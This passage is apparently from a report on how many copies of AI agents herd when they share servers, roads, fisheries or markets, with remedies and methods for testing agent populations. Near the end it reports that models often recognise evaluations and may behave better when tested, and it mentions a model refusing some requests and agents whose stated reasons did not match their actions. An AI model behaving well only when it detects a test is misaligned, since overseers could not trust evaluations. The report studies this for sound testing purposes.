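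Once the agents knew that A was working, too many of them used it. In the final round, nine jobs remained, and A could complete six and B two. Every agent saw a record showing that A had just served a request. GPT-6 Luna, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 sent nearly every job to A and completed about six of a possible eight. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite sent two thirds of its jobs to B and completed 4.9. If each agent had independently picked A with probability 0.74, they would have completed 7.4 on average.

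Telling Luna and Haiku agents that nine of them were competing didn't solve the problem. Adding a different, unexplained random number to each agent's prompt helped two of the models. Sol's completed jobs rose from 6.0 to 7.4, and Gemini's from 4.9 to 7.4.

To find out why, the researchers compared groups in which all nine agents saw the same number with groups in which each saw a different one. Both conditions used the same set of numbers, and the total share of requests sent to A hardly changed. But Sol completed 5.1 jobs with shared numbers and 7.3 with different ones, and Gemini completed 5.5 and 7.3 respectively. The models were using the number to choose a server, so agents with the same number tended to make the same choice.

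This remedy wouldn't work for every fleet. Haiku kept choosing A whatever its agents' numbers were, and Opus refused a third of the requests that contained a number. An explicit rule worked for Haiku and Sol. It assigned agents with a number below 0.22 to B and the rest to A, and both models followed it exactly and completed 7.5 jobs. A rule that covered only the agents with low numbers raised Haiku's total but lowered Luna's from 6.3 to 5.3, because many of the Luna agents that were free to choose also went to B.

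Haiku agents also lost nothing by all choosing A when they had room or time to spare, either because six jobs were left instead of nine or because they had one more round to finish the jobs.

Information about other agents' requests helped in some cases and hurt in others. When neither server had failed, Luna agents that saw the previous round's request counts kept choosing the same server as each other. All 16 went to A, the ten that A rejected all went to B, and the eight that B rejected all went back to A. They finished sooner when they couldn't see the counts. During the recovery, however, agents could tell from the counts that A was working again. Haiku agents with one version of the instructions missed 20% of their deadlines when they saw the counts and 74% when they didn't.

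### Agents that make their own dice

Models that reason before answering may look for something random in the prompt when they need to choose differently from one another. In *Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) put agents in groups of four and asked each to decide whether to take part in an activity. The group's loss was the squared difference between the fraction that took part and a target of one third. Each prompt also contained an identifier, a long string of random digits and letters with no stated purpose.

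GPT-6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash behaved as though they read the identifier as a very large number and took part if it fell in the lowest third of the possible range. This worked well when each agent had its own identifier, with an average loss of 0.04 to 0.05, slightly lower than the 0.056 expected if each agent independently took part with probability one third.

When all four agents saw the same identifier, they all made the same choice in 91% of Sol groups and 88% of Gemini groups, compared with about 20% expected by chance. The loss rose to about 0.2, worse than the 0.11 that would result if nobody ever took part. Each agent still took part about as often as before, so checking agents one at a time would not reveal the problem.

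Even identifiers that are all different can cause trouble if they begin with the time of creation, as one common format does. All identifiers created around now then have similar first digits and fall low in the range. When agents had identifiers in this format, 95% of Sol agents and 93% of Gemini agents took part instead of a third. A fleet handling thousands of bookings or orders may well use such identifiers.

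Telling the agents to choose randomly and independently reduced the problem but didn't eliminate it. When agents shared an identifier, all the agents in a group still made the same choice in 61% of Sol groups and 69% of Gemini groups. When each agent instead received a private random number, Sol, Gemini and GPT-6 Luna used it correctly in all 768 answers.

Using models from different developers might not help much either, since Sol and the Gemini models agreed on more than 90% of choices when they saw the same identifiers, but the researchers didn't test mixed groups. Luna followed its identifier less consistently, and three of the models, including Sol, ignored it when they answered without reasoning.

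The way software describes a situation may also affect whether agents move together. In *How a shared state is described determines whether AI agents synchronize*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) placed 17 agents on a circle and let each one move forward, move back or stay after reading the others' relative positions. GPT-5.4 mini agents ended up close together in all 12 runs when they read the positions as a few summary statistics, but never when they read them as a histogram. By contrast, when each move covered more distance, Claude Haiku 4.5 agents came together in every run with histograms and in none with summary statistics.

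An operator that finds a format safe for one model therefore can't assume it is safe for another. But these agents had no goal and no scarce resource to share, so the experiment is weak evidence of how large the effect would be on a road or an exchange.

### When more capable agents did worse

In *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, Mori and Johnson (2026) studied agents that repeatedly decide whether to request a limited resource. In the main comparison, four agents competed for two places. Larger models (GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5) overloaded the resource in 72.5% of rounds, and smaller ones (GPT-3.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3 Haiku) in 53.8%. Four agents deciding by coin toss would overload it in 31.25% of rounds. Mori and Johnson suggest that capable models detect the same patterns in recent attendance and so make the same choice.

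The coin-toss comparison is a little unfair, because the agents' goal wasn't to prevent overload. Each agent gained a point for requesting when there was room or holding back when there wasn't, and lost a point otherwise. In the equilibrium where selfish players all use the same mixed strategy, each would request the resource about 65% of the time, and they would overload it in about 57% of rounds. The smaller models came close to that, so only the larger ones did clearly worse than selfish players should.

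It's also unclear whether size caused the difference. The runs varied in the personalities the prompts gave the agents and in how much randomness the researchers added, and Mori and Johnson report no significance test for the comparison. Personality alone had a much larger effect. When three agents competed for one place, cautious agents overloaded it in 25% of rounds and optimistic ones in 89%.

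In *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, Johnson (2026) ran a related game with seven agents built on tiny, old models such as GPT-2. Each model predicted the next round's demand from a list of recent totals. Other software then converted the prediction into a probability and used it to decide at random whether the agent made a request. Johnson compared populations with different combinations of three features: a variety of models, learning from results, and a tendency to form groups.

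When fewer than about half of the agents could get a place, the simplest population overloaded the resource least. With more places, the populations with both varied models and learning did best, and overload fell almost to zero. Forming groups helped when places were scarce because it broke up larger herds. With only one place, the agents in the most elaborate population overloaded it in 91.5% of rounds, while those that tended to follow their model's prediction won 84% of the time.

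"Intelligence" in the paper's title means variety, learning and grouping, not a more capable model. The simplest population is a calculation in which each agent makes a request with a probability equal to the number of places divided by the number of agents, so average demand matches the number of places from the start. The experiment supports the idea that independent random choices are hard to beat when a resource is scarce, but it can't show what happens as language models improve.

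Other evidence on capability is mixed. Ross and colleagues found that more capable models tend to resemble one another more, which should hurt whenever agents need to make different choices. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026), a study of power in groups of AI agents, cites one experiment in which reasoning models left more of the work of cooperation and punishment to others, and another in which agents managed a shared resource better after considering future consequences. Thinking ahead seems most useful when the right action is the same for every agent.

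### Why "what if everybody did that?" works on a lake

The best-known example is GovSim, a simulation that Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Cooperate or Collapse*. In one version, five copies of a model share a lake like the one in *Kant-Q*. The lake can supply each agent with 10 tons of fish a month indefinitely. Every month the agents privately choose how much to catch, then see one another's catches and discuss them.

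Most of the 15 models destroyed the lake, or an equivalent pasture or river, within two months. The best, GPT-4o, preserved the resource for the full 12 months in 53% of runs. Talking helped, since agents that couldn't communicate overused the resource by 22%. When each agent's memory included an added sentence saying that the stock would shrink the following month if everyone took more than a certain amount, the resource lasted four months longer on average.

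*Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues, 2025) repeated the lake experiment and added newer models. With the extra sentence, GPT-4o mini kept the fish for 12 months instead of one, and Llama 3 8B for 12 instead of two. DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o kept the fish for 12 months without the sentence, while two Llama 2 models failed in the first month with or without it. Each setup had only three runs, and all of these models are now old.

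The sentence asking what would happen if everybody took too much encouraged moral reflection, but it also told the agents how much they could safely take. Few models could work out that amount reliably, and when Piatti and colleagues asked them to choose an amount on their own, none picked a sustainable one more than 30% of the time. The result for GPT-4o in the replication suggests that being given the number mattered a great deal. Each GPT-4o agent caught 116 tons over the year with the sentence, out of a possible 120, but only 71 tons without it.

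The results from the lake and the two roads are consistent. On the lake, taking 10 tons is the right answer for every agent. On the roads, as with the two servers, asking the question about each option rules out both. The warning raised it about only one road, so nearly all the agents took the other.

An agent that asked about both roads might realize that it needs a mixed strategy but still have trouble carrying one out. When Ezaki and colleagues told agents to take part with probability one third and gave them no identifier, Sol took part in 3% of answers and Gemini in none. A fleet that follows a random rule should therefore get its random numbers from ordinary software, not from the model.

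Roles can also distinguish agents. *Theory of Scene* had two copies of a model collect eight balls in ten steps. In one version, a ball counted only if exactly one agent reached for it, and in another, only if both did. Without randomness, the copies never completed the version that required them to split up, even when one was called Leader and the other Follower, because those names didn't indicate who should take which ball. Predicting each other's moves helped them split up but made them worse at choosing the same ball.

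The copies did much better when prompted to work out whether the task required matching or splitting up, and then to use their roles to divide the work. They succeeded 99.6% of the time across all versions of the test, compared with 71.1% when they tried to predict each other. This method only works if the agents have roles that all of them know. Two copies in a small team can easily have such roles, but 200,000 savers' agents on an anonymous exchange don't unless their operators assign them.

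## Limits, delays and signals that restrain a fleet

If agents can't divide a scarce resource among themselves, somebody else has to write the rule. In *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, a framework written for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) argue that voluntary restraint doesn't protect a shared resource, because organisations whose agents hold back soon lose out to those whose agents don't. They want a shared authority to enforce limits, and cite research showing that people can sustain a shared resource with monitoring, enforceable quotas and penalties that start small and grow.

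That argument is weaker when restraint has almost no downside. A client rarely minds if an agent downloads a file ten minutes later, so an operator can adopt such a delay without waiting for its rivals to do the same.

### Caps, and who sells first

A broker might forbid each agent to trade more than 1% of a stock's daily volume. If the stock trades 10 million shares a day, an agent that sells 100 shares accounts for 0.001% of the volume, a thousandth of its limit. But if 20,000 agents do the same, together they sell 2 million shares, or 20% of the volume. To keep the fleet's total to 5%, the broker would have to limit each agent to 25 shares, which would be far too strict on a day when only a few agents were selling.

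A cap on each operator has the same weakness. If ten operators each ran 2,000 of these agents, each operator would sell 2% of the volume, and a 5% cap per operator wouldn't slow any of them.

A 5% cap on the whole fleet limits its selling to 500,000 shares a day, so the sale takes four days. If daily volatility is 2% and buyers absorb half of the backlog each day, as in the earlier example of slow selling, the square-root law implies that the fleet's selling costs the average client about 0.44% instead of 0.60%, a saving of $16 on a $10,000 holding. But over the three extra days, the price typically moves about 3.5%, or $350, for unrelated reasons. It could move either way, but many clients would pay $16 to avoid the risk. The cap looks much more useful against a sudden burst of selling, for which the square-root estimate may be far too low.

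A cap also creates a queue, and somebody has to decide who goes first.

| Rationing rule | What happens on the first day | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| First come, first served | The 5,000 fastest agents sell everything | Agents race for a place |
| Lottery | 5,000 clients chosen at random sell everything | Clients with identical holdings get different prices |
| Equal shares per account | Every client sells 25 shares | A client can gain by opening more accounts |
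| In proportion to requests | Every client sells a quarter of what its agent asked for | Agents ask for more than they want to sell |
| By need | Clients who need cash soonest sell everything | Clients exaggerate their need |
| Auction | The highest bidders sell everything | Poorer clients wait longest |

Engineers have argued for decades about whether equal shares are fair. Briscoe calls it "unsubstantiated dogma" that giving every internet data flow an equal rate is fair, since a person who opens ten connections gets ten shares. Tuman (2026), in *GitHub's Recent Crisis Has a Simple Fix*, expects coding agents to escape simple rate limits in the same way, by running more threads in parallel, and proposes one queue per organisation. The source is only a consultant's blog post, but the loophole is real. However, one queue per organisation would give a firm with 10,000 programmers no more capacity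 than a firm with ten.

For savings, an operator can divide the limit in proportion to requests and check each request against the client's holdings. Agents then can't ask for more than they could sell, and two half-sized accounts get the same total as one full-sized account. If the operator collects requests over a fixed period before dividing the limit, an agent gains nothing by being a second faster.

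The operator should also measure trading volume over previous weeks, not the previous minute. Reid and colleagues say the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010 temporarily erased about $1 trillion from American share prices. During the crash, one large seller's program was set to sell futures at 9% of the previous minute's volume, whatever the price. Fast traders passed the same contracts back and forth, which raised the volume, so the program sold faster.

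### Random delays

Few websites can cope when 100,000 agents all request the same page in one second. If each agent first waited a random time of up to ten minutes, the site would receive about 167 requests per second on average and a little over 200 in the busiest second. Agents would wait five minutes on average.

A server that can handle 100 requests a second would still fall behind, so the requests must be spread over a longer window. Spreading them over half an hour lowers the rate to 56 a second. Whoever sets the window therefore needs to know roughly how large the fleet is and how much the server can handle, and an agent normally knows neither.

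British law already requires a random delay for electric-car chargers. Under *The Electric Vehicles (Smart Charge Points) Regulations 2021*, a charger must by default wait a random time of up to 600 seconds, chosen to the nearest second, before it starts charging or changes its charging rate. It must also support delays of up to 1,800 seconds and allow the maximum to be changed remotely. Similar remote control would have let Netgear correct the routers that flooded Wisconsin's time server.

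The exceptions to the charger delay would suit AI agents too. The owner can cancel the delay. A charger also skips it if something else has already applied an equivalent one, so that delays don't add up, or if the charger is helping to balance the grid quickly. An agent that buys while the fleet is selling helps to balance a market in the same way, and delaying its order would make the fall in prices worse.

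NESO, which operates Britain's electricity system, cites forecasts of 12 to 26 million electric vehicles in 2035. If 2% of them started charging at the same moment on typical 7-kilowatt chargers, demand would jump by 1.7 to 3.6 gigawatts (GW), a far more severe shock than the one that cut off supplies in August 2019. Random delays that spread the 3.6 GW over ten minutes would slow the rise to 6 megawatts a second, but they wouldn't reduce the total. If 20% of the larger fleet responded to a cheap tariff, demand would still grow by 3.6 GW every minute for ten minutes, and NESO warns of rapid increases of this kind even with random delays.

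The government may extend these requirements. The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Smart Secure Electricity Systems (SSES) Programme* (2025) consulted until February 2026 on draft rules that would put chargers and other smart appliances under a single framework that includes requirements for grid stability.

Drivers have little reason to cancel an overnight delay of a few minutes, but a saver's agent has a strong reason to cancel one while the price is falling. In a market, the delay therefore has to be imposed where agents can't skip it. Reid and colleagues suggest mandatory delays between an agent's decision and the resulting transaction, partly to give regulators and sellers time to respond. The delay still has to be random, because a fixed one would only make all the agents act together later.

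### The 50.2 hertz problem

European power grids run at a frequency of 50 hertz (Hz), or 50 cycles a second. The frequency rises when generators supply more power than people use and falls when they supply less. Until 2011, German rules required solar installations on local networks to disconnect as soon as the frequency reached 50.2 Hz.

Rooftop solar systems had to switch off at unusual grid frequencies for safety. ENTSO-E's *Dispersed Generation Impact on Continental Europe Region Security* (2014) explains that an unusual frequency can mean a local network has lost its connection to the main grid, and that a generator that keeps such a network live can endanger people. One rooftop system switching off has no noticeable effect on the grid. But about 9 GW of solar power could have switched off together on a sunny day, according to *Grid-related ancillary services*, a page from Germany's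 economics ministry (BMWi). The European grid's reserves could cover a sudden loss of only 3 GW, so the safety rule could have contributed to a blackout.

Old systems needed their settings changed one at a time. FNN's *Study on the 50.2Hz Problem* (2011), by network operators and the solar industry, counted about 315,000 systems that needed changes, most of which would require a visit from a technician. The study estimated that the work would take about three years and cost €65–175 million, or roughly €200–550 per system.

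The *Verordnung zur Gewährleistung der technischen Sicherheit und Systemstabilität des Elektrizitätsversorgungsnetzes* (Bundesministerium der Justiz, 2012) required the work. Where possible, an inverter (the device that connects solar panels to the grid) had to reduce its output gradually as the frequency rose. Simpler inverters on local networks got one of 16 fixed cut-offs between 50.25 and 51 Hz, which network operators had to spread evenly over the total capacity. If all 9 GW had used such cut-offs, each step would have removed about 0.56 GW, well within the reserve. Each step also lowers the frequency, so the later ones may never happen. Inverters had to wait at least 30 seconds before reconnecting, to stop them from switching on and off repeatedly.

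The deadlines ran from August 2013 for the largest systems to December 2014 for the smallest. By August 2014, technicians had converted about 200,000 systems, according to pv magazine (2014). About 90,000 medium-sized systems were due by May 2014, but the work ran late because it needed the cooperation of many network operators, owners, installers and manufacturers. Clean Energy Wire reports that gradual reduction has been compulsory for new solar inverters across Europe since 2018 and has helped to steady the grid.

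Wind farms and other generators had a more dangerous setting. BMWi says that 27 GW of them would have disconnected if the frequency fell to 49.5 Hz, when the grid would already have been short of power. Each disconnection would have lowered the frequency further, so giving generators different cut-offs would only have slowed the collapse. The amended ordinance instead required these generators to stay connected down to 47.5 Hz.

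A rule that sells shares when their price falls resembles the 49.5 Hz setting, because each sale lowers the price further. Varying the thresholds was still the most effective single remedy in Kohli's simulation. Varying them helps less when the market jumps. If clients' agents are set to sell at different volatilities between 18% and 22%, and volatility goes from 15% to 30% overnight, they all sell the next morning. An operator should therefore also ask whether each client's rule needs to trigger so early.

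### How internet traffic slows itself down

A *congestion signal* is a measurement or price that shows a user how heavily loaded a venue is. The internet has relied on such signals since the late 1980s, after computers that kept resending data caused severe congestion.

Chiu and Jain (1989), in *Analysis of the Increase and Decrease Algorithms for Congestion Avoidance*, studied users who share a link and get only one bit of information, which tells them whether the link is overloaded. Each user follows the same rule:

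If the link has room, change your rate from x to x + a

If it is overloaded, change your rate from x to bx, where b is less than 1

Say the link can carry 100 packets a second, a is 5 and b is ½. Alice sends 10 packets a second and Bob sends 70. Each adds 5 per round until they reach 25 and 85, which together exceed the link's capacity. They halve their rates to 12.5 and 42.5, then climb to 37.5 and 67.5 and halve again, to 18.75 and 33.75. Adding the same amount to both rates leaves the gap between them unchanged, but halving the rates also halves the gap, from 60 to 30 to 15. Their rates become nearly equal while the total keeps climbing past the link's capacity and falling back.

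Other combinations don't do this. If users add and subtract fixed amounts, the gap between them never narrows. If they multiply in both directions, Bob always sends seven times as much as Alice.

Neither of them needs to know the link's capacity or how many others are using it. Chiu and Jain also assume that everybody gets the same signal and reacts at the same moment, as a fleet of copies would. Acting alike does little harm here because each reaction is moderate and the next signal corrects it. It caused harm in the two-server example because each agent had to make a single all-or-nothing choice.

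TCP, the standard that controls most internet connections, uses this idea. Allman, Paxson and Blanton (2009), in *TCP Congestion Control*, set out the rules in terms of the *window*, the amount of data that a sender may have on its way at once:

1. Start with a window of a few packets and roughly double it on every round trip.
2. After reaching a threshold, add about one packet per round trip.
3. If a packet goes missing but later ones arrive, halve the window and continue.
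4. If no confirmation arrives in time, go back to one packet and start again.

A sender may be more cautious than this but must not be more aggressive. A coding agent could treat requests to GitHub the same way, adding one parallel request while responses are fast and halving the number of parallel requests when responses slow down.

This works less well when each agent in a fleet has only one thing to do, because an agent with a single order can't send half of it as a test and adjust. Even cautious increases add up. If 100,000 agents each add one request a second, the load rises by 100,000 requests a second. An operator can solve both problems by applying the rule to its clients' combined traffic.

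### Users who ignore the signal

If a third user, Carol, joins Alice and Bob's link and always sends 60 packets a second, Alice and Bob have to share the remaining 40. If Carol sends 100, they get almost nothing. *Promoting the Use of End-to-End Congestion Control in the Internet* (Floyd and Fall, 1999) reports simulations in which one sender that ignored congestion could shut out three that followed TCP's rules.

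When the router gave each sender an equal turn, the selfish one got only about a quarter of the link. But equal turns did not solve the problem when there were more selfish senders. In one simulation, a well-behaved sender shared a link with three selfish ones, whose data was thrown away at a slower link further on. The shared link carried only 10% of the useful data it could have, and equal turns raised this to 35%. Floyd and Fall warn that a very large number of tiny uncontrolled flows could cause a collapse however the router allots turns, and a fleet of agents that each make one request would look much like this.

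They concluded that the internet had grown too large to trust every user and programmer, so routers should identify and restrict senders that don't slow down. McCullough, Raghavan and Snoeren write in *The Role of End-to-End Congestion Control in Networks with Fairness-Enforcing Routers* that network operators have increasingly installed equipment that enforces fair shares. Wikidata's safeguard has no such enforcement.

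### Congestion prices

A price carries more information than a one-bit signal. Suppose a website can handle 100 requests a second, and three operators are willing to spend $10, $10 and $30 an hour on access. If the site charges 50 cents an hour for each request per second, they buy 20, 20 and 60, which fills its capacity. The site can find this price without knowing their budgets by raising it when there are too many requests and lowering it when it has spare capacity.

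Kelly, Maulloo and Tan (1998), in *Rate control in communication networks*, proved that rules similar to TCP's can reach this kind of allocation across a large network. They interpret congestion signals as *shadow prices*, the amount by which users' total benefit would rise if the network had one more unit of capacity. ICIR's *Global Optimization with End-to-End Congestion* summarises a related result by Kelly that sharing capacity in proportion to what users choose to pay gives the greatest total benefit, if each extra unit is worth less to a user than the one before. That total measures benefit by willingness to pay, though, so a rich client's mild preference can outweigh a poor client's urgent need.

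A price can also fix Pigou's two roads. When 500 drivers use the short road, one more driver delays the others by a total of half an hour, so the toll should be worth half an hour of a driver's time. Half an hour on the short road plus the toll is then equivalent to the hour on the long road, and selfish drivers will split evenly. But no driver is better off than before unless the toll is returned, because the entire gain, worth 250 hours of drivers' time, goes to whoever collects it.

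Prices that change for everyone at once can lead many agents to react at the same time. NESO's *Resilient Electric Vehicle Charging* warns that Britain's half-hourly electricity market may cause large jumps in demand whenever the price changes. Samende, Akshaya and colleagues (2025), in *Herding from uncoordinated smart charging of EVs*, note that researchers had often predicted such herding but had little evidence from real networks. Free information can have the same effect, as the shared warning did in Ezaki and colleagues' road experiment. A venue can reduce the problem by changing prices in small steps or adding random delays.

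### A penalty in the agent's objective

A developer could also make the agent count other people's losses. Let x be the amount that the agent uses, B(x) its client's benefit, h the loss that each unit of use causes each other user, N the agent's estimate of how many other users there are, and λ the weight it gives to their losses. The agent then maximizes

B(x) − λNhx

When λ is 0 it ignores everybody else, and when λ is 1 it counts their losses as much as its client's.

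The weak point is N. On the lake described earlier, very many selfish fishers spend 800 hours fishing, although 400 would be best. Suppose they all use the penalty with λ = 1, but their estimate of N is r times the true number. An hour of fishing is worth 8 − E/100 fish more than an hour of free time, where E is the total hours, and the penalty is rE/100. They stop when the two are equal, which gives

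E = 800/(1 + r)

| Estimated number ÷ true number | Total hours | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1/10 | 727 | 33% |
| 1/2 | 533 | 89% |
| 1 | 400 | 100% |
| 2 | 267 | 89% |
| 10 | 73 | 33% |

Misjudging N by a factor of two does little harm, but misjudging it by a factor of ten wastes two thirds of the gain, whether the fishers fish too much or too little as a result. An agent that can't tell whether it has 2,000 copies or 200,000 could guess 20,000 and be wrong by a factor of ten either way. Setting λ wrong by the same factor does the same damage, since only the product of λ and N matters.

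Johnson argues that the ratio of capacity to population, which determined whether sophisticated agents did better or worse in that experiment, can be known before any agent ships. That may be true of devices that share a fixed number of charging slots, but the number of savers' agents trying to sell depends on the day's news.

The agent can often do better by measuring congestion than by counting copies. A fisher who catches six fish an hour, when an empty lake would yield ten, can work out that each hour of fishing reduces the others' combined catch by four. The penalty then works like a congestion charge that the agent imposes on itself. As with the two servers, this fails when everybody acts at once.

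A written instruction to be considerate is even less precise. Reid and colleagues warn that an agent may ignore a resource's sustainability unless told to consider it, and even then may weigh it against short-term gains differently than its principal intended. Ordinary software that adds a known charge to each option is easier to check.

### Where each rule belongs

| Rule | In the agent | With the operator | At the venue |
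|---|---|---|---|
| Cap | Can't see the total | Limits only its own clients | Limits everyone, but can't see who needs cash |
| Random delay | Works if going early gains nothing | Can stop agents from skipping it | Can delay trades, but web requests have already arrived |
| Varied thresholds | Can draw one at random | Can spread them evenly and suit each client | Can't see them |
| Congestion signal | Suits agents that make many requests | Suits many agents with one task each | Measures the load and restricts users who ignore it |
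| Price | Weighs it against the client's benefit | Can share the cost among clients | Sets and collects it |
| Penalty | Needs an estimate of the crowd | Can supply a count of its own agents | Can't set it, but can charge a price instead |

Reid and colleagues list no measure an organisation could take alone against overused resources or destabilising mass reactions. They rely on agreements between organisations and on shared infrastructure. That seems too pessimistic, since an operator can stagger its own clients' downloads and risk rules. But if several operators share a fleet, only the venue, or someone who collects figures from every operator, can enforce a cap on it.

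The venue also has to recognise a fleet before it can count it. Pattison and colleagues want agents to declare their purpose and whom they act for, and platforms to disclose how they treat agents. A venue that limits fleets would also need to know who operates each agent and which model it runs on. But if the venue slows only agents that identify themselves, it gives agents a reason to pose as people.

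### A specification for a savings agent

An operator whose agents manage people's savings could combine several of these measures. The numbers below are illustrative.

1. Scope: These rules apply whenever the agent decides when to buy or sell. They do not apply to orders that the client places by hand.
2. Signal: The agent sends each request to the operator's order desk, a program that adds up all clients' requests for each security and compares the total with average daily volume over the past 20 days. If the desk doesn't answer, the agent retries after random and increasingly long waits, and tells the client after three failures.
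3. Limit: If the clients' net selling is below 1% of average volume, the desk sends each order after a random delay of up to ten minutes. Above 1%, it spreads the orders over the day and sells at most 5% of average volume. It divides this limit in proportion to requests, after checking them against holdings, and gives everybody who sells that day the same average price. The same limits apply to net buying. Orders that go against the fleet's direction skip the delay.
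4. Urgent need: A client who needs cash within five days sells first, up to the amount needed. The operator pays the money into the client's bank account and accepts no new investment from that client for 30 days.
5. Notice: The operator explains these rules and gets the client's consent when the account opens. If the desk holds back an order, the agent immediately tells the client how much it has sold, when it expects to sell the rest, and how to claim urgent need or sell by hand.
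6. Log: The desk records every request, the total at that moment, the delay, any claim of urgency, the price and the notice sent. It reports daily totals to the regulator in confidence.

The 30-day wait discourages false claims, because a client who only wanted to sell ahead of others would have to stay out of the market. The notice omits how many other clients are selling, since that could start a race to sell. Clients can sell by hand, much as the charger owner can cancel, and they do so at different times. The log also lets the operator test whether its agents follow the rules.

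In the example with 20,000 sellers, suppose 1,000 of them need their money at once. They sell all 100,000 of their shares on the first day. The other 19,000 clients split the 400,000 sales left for that day, so each sells about 21 shares on the first day and about 26 on each of the next three.

The 5% limit is the part most likely to hurt clients. If other operators' agents all sell on the first day, this operator's patient clients will still hold most of their shares after the price has fallen. Until a venue or regulator sets a common limit, the operator should choose the daily pace best for its clients, which may well be faster than 5%.

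## Testing and monitoring a population of agents

An operator could test a savings agent by showing one copy a falling share price and checking that it sells sensibly. This test can't show whether a thousand copies selling together would drive the price down sharply for one another. In the earlier example of a share with $200 million of daily trading, a single $20,000 sale moves the price by 2 basis points, which is too little to reveal whether the agent takes the copies' combined effect into account.

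Testing the same copy many times doesn't help either. In the two-server example, agents that all start from the same random seed overload one server. But a tester who runs one agent 1,000 times, with a new seed each time, will see it pick each server about half the time, as it should.

An agent's stated reasons are also poor evidence. In the two-road experiment, agents said they were avoiding a crowd, but nearly all of them joined one. Finding out whether a fleet shows restraint requires a *population test*, which puts many agents in a shared environment and scores the joint outcome.

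### Running 1,000 copies

To test the savings agent, the tester simulates an exchange where the same share trades with a daily volatility of 2%. Each copy of the agent gets $20,000 of the share and an instruction to move the money somewhere safer if the company runs into trouble.

1. Fix the scenario: one news story, one starting price and one set of orders from other traders.
2. Run it with 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 copies.
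3. Vary what the copies share. Give them all the same true story, then the same false one, then stories from different sources. Do the same with prompts, random seeds and the time the news arrives.
4. Measure how far the price falls and how much clients and outsiders lose.
5. Repeat with other models, with mixtures of models, and with people.
6. Repeat with new stories, and after every change to the model or prompt.

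If every copy sells at once and the square-root law holds, the results look like this:

| Copies | Share of daily volume | Fall in price | Average client's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 2 basis points | $3 |
| 10 | 0.1% | 6 basis points | $8 |
| 100 | 1% | 20 basis points | $27 |
| 1,000 | 10% | 63 basis points | $84 |

Each tenfold increase in copies multiplies the fall in price by about 3.2. If the copies bought and sold independently with even odds, most of their orders would cancel, and the typical price move would grow by a factor of only 1.8. A factor above 3.2 suggests that the copies are reacting to one another, perhaps because they treat a falling price as a sign of trouble. A test with ten copies could easily miss this reaction.

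Testers can vary the shared input to measure how much of the damage comes from having one source of news, and to check whether a remedy still works when that source is wrong. In Kohli's simulation, false pessimism at every model provider caused a fall of 122 basis points. Slower trading, varied risk rules and a participation breaker together reduced the fall to 64 basis points.

A test run with 1,000 copies of an agent is closer to one observation of the fleet than to 1,000, because one misleading story can fool most of them. To be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of stories cause a crash, a tester needs about 300 different stories without a crash, which takes 300,000 agent runs. Fewer copies are enough if they can't see the price or one another, because the share of 100 copies that sell is then a fair guide to the share of 1,000. If they can see the price fall, the tester has to run all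 1,000.

The tester should also reuse the same prices and clients when comparing agents with and without a rule, as Kohli did. Otherwise the tester could mistake the effect of chance differences in prices or clients for the effect of the rule.

The test should include people because they may adapt to the agents, as they did in the two-road experiment. The tester should score them separately from the agents' clients. Some of the other agents should come from operators with no restraint rule, since a restrained fleet will rarely operate alone in a market.

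### What counts as a pass

If the tester scored only the damage to the market, an agent that never traded would score best. The tightest participation breaker that Kohli tried cut the tail loss by 59%, compared with 35% for the looser one described earlier, but it restricted trading on 54% of days. The criteria for passing therefore have to account for harm to principals too. The thresholds below are illustrative.

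| Measure | Threshold |
|---|---|
| Largest fall in price with 1,000 copies | At least a third smaller than if all sell at once |
| Growth in the fall from 100 to 1,000 copies | No more than 3.2 times |
| Average client's loss from price impact | No larger than if all sell at once |
| Clients who urgently need cash | 99% get it on time |
| Outsiders who sell during the same week | No worse off on average than if all sell at once |
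| One copy alone in a quiet market | Sells as promptly as an agent without the rule |
| Notice | The agent tells its client about every delay |

Spreading the sales evenly over five days, as in the earlier slow-selling example, would cut the largest fall from 63 basis points to 39, which meets the first threshold. The average client would lose about $58 to price impact instead of $84. But unrelated price moves during the wait would typically change what each client receives by about $440 in either direction. An operator that asks clients to accept the delay should show them both figures.

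The result for outsiders is less encouraging.

| End of day | Fall if all sell at once | Fall if they spread sales over five days |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63 basis points | 28 basis points |
| 2 | 45 | 35 |
| 3 | 32 | 37 |
| 4 | 22 | 39 |
| 5 | 16 | 39 |

A pension fund that has to sell on the first day gains a lot when the agents sell slowly, but one that sells on the fifth day loses. Outsiders who sell evenly through the week lose about 36 basis points whether the agents sell quickly or slowly. In this simple market, slower selling helps the fleet's own clients and mostly moves the harm to outsiders from one day to another. Slower selling would help outsiders overall if a deep fall set off forced sales or scared buyers away, so the tester has to include those effects to find out whether it does. A test that stopped after the first day would greatly overstate the rule's benefit.

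### How a test can mislead

An agent that crashes, misuses its tools or refuses the task, as Claude Opus 5.5 sometimes did in the server experiment, sells nothing, so in a test with many agents it can be mistaken for one that is waiting deliberately. Running one copy in a quiet market, where it has no reason to wait, helps testers distinguish failure from restraint. They should also check the log to confirm that the operator's order desk, not an error, caused each delay.

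Agents may behave better when they recognise a test. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Joe Needham and colleagues asked models to tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. Given one transcript of each kind, Gemini 2.5 Pro would pick out the test 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people, and newer models may well do better. Testing more copies of an agent doesn't solve this problem. If one copy notices that a company in the test's news story doesn't exist, the others probably will too, and they may all behave well during the test.

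An operator can check whether a test is realistic by comparing its results with live records. If 5% of agents sold within a minute in the test but 60% did so after similar real news, the test was not realistic. The operator can also run new agents on live news and prices while holding back their orders. This makes the test harder for the agents to recognise, but the price can't react to orders that never reach the exchange.

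A simulated market has the opposite weakness, since its price reacts only as the tester assumed. A tester who assumes that buyers never withdraw could approve a dangerous fleet. It would be safer to use several simulated markets, including one where buyers leave as the price falls, and to check that each can reproduce a known crash.

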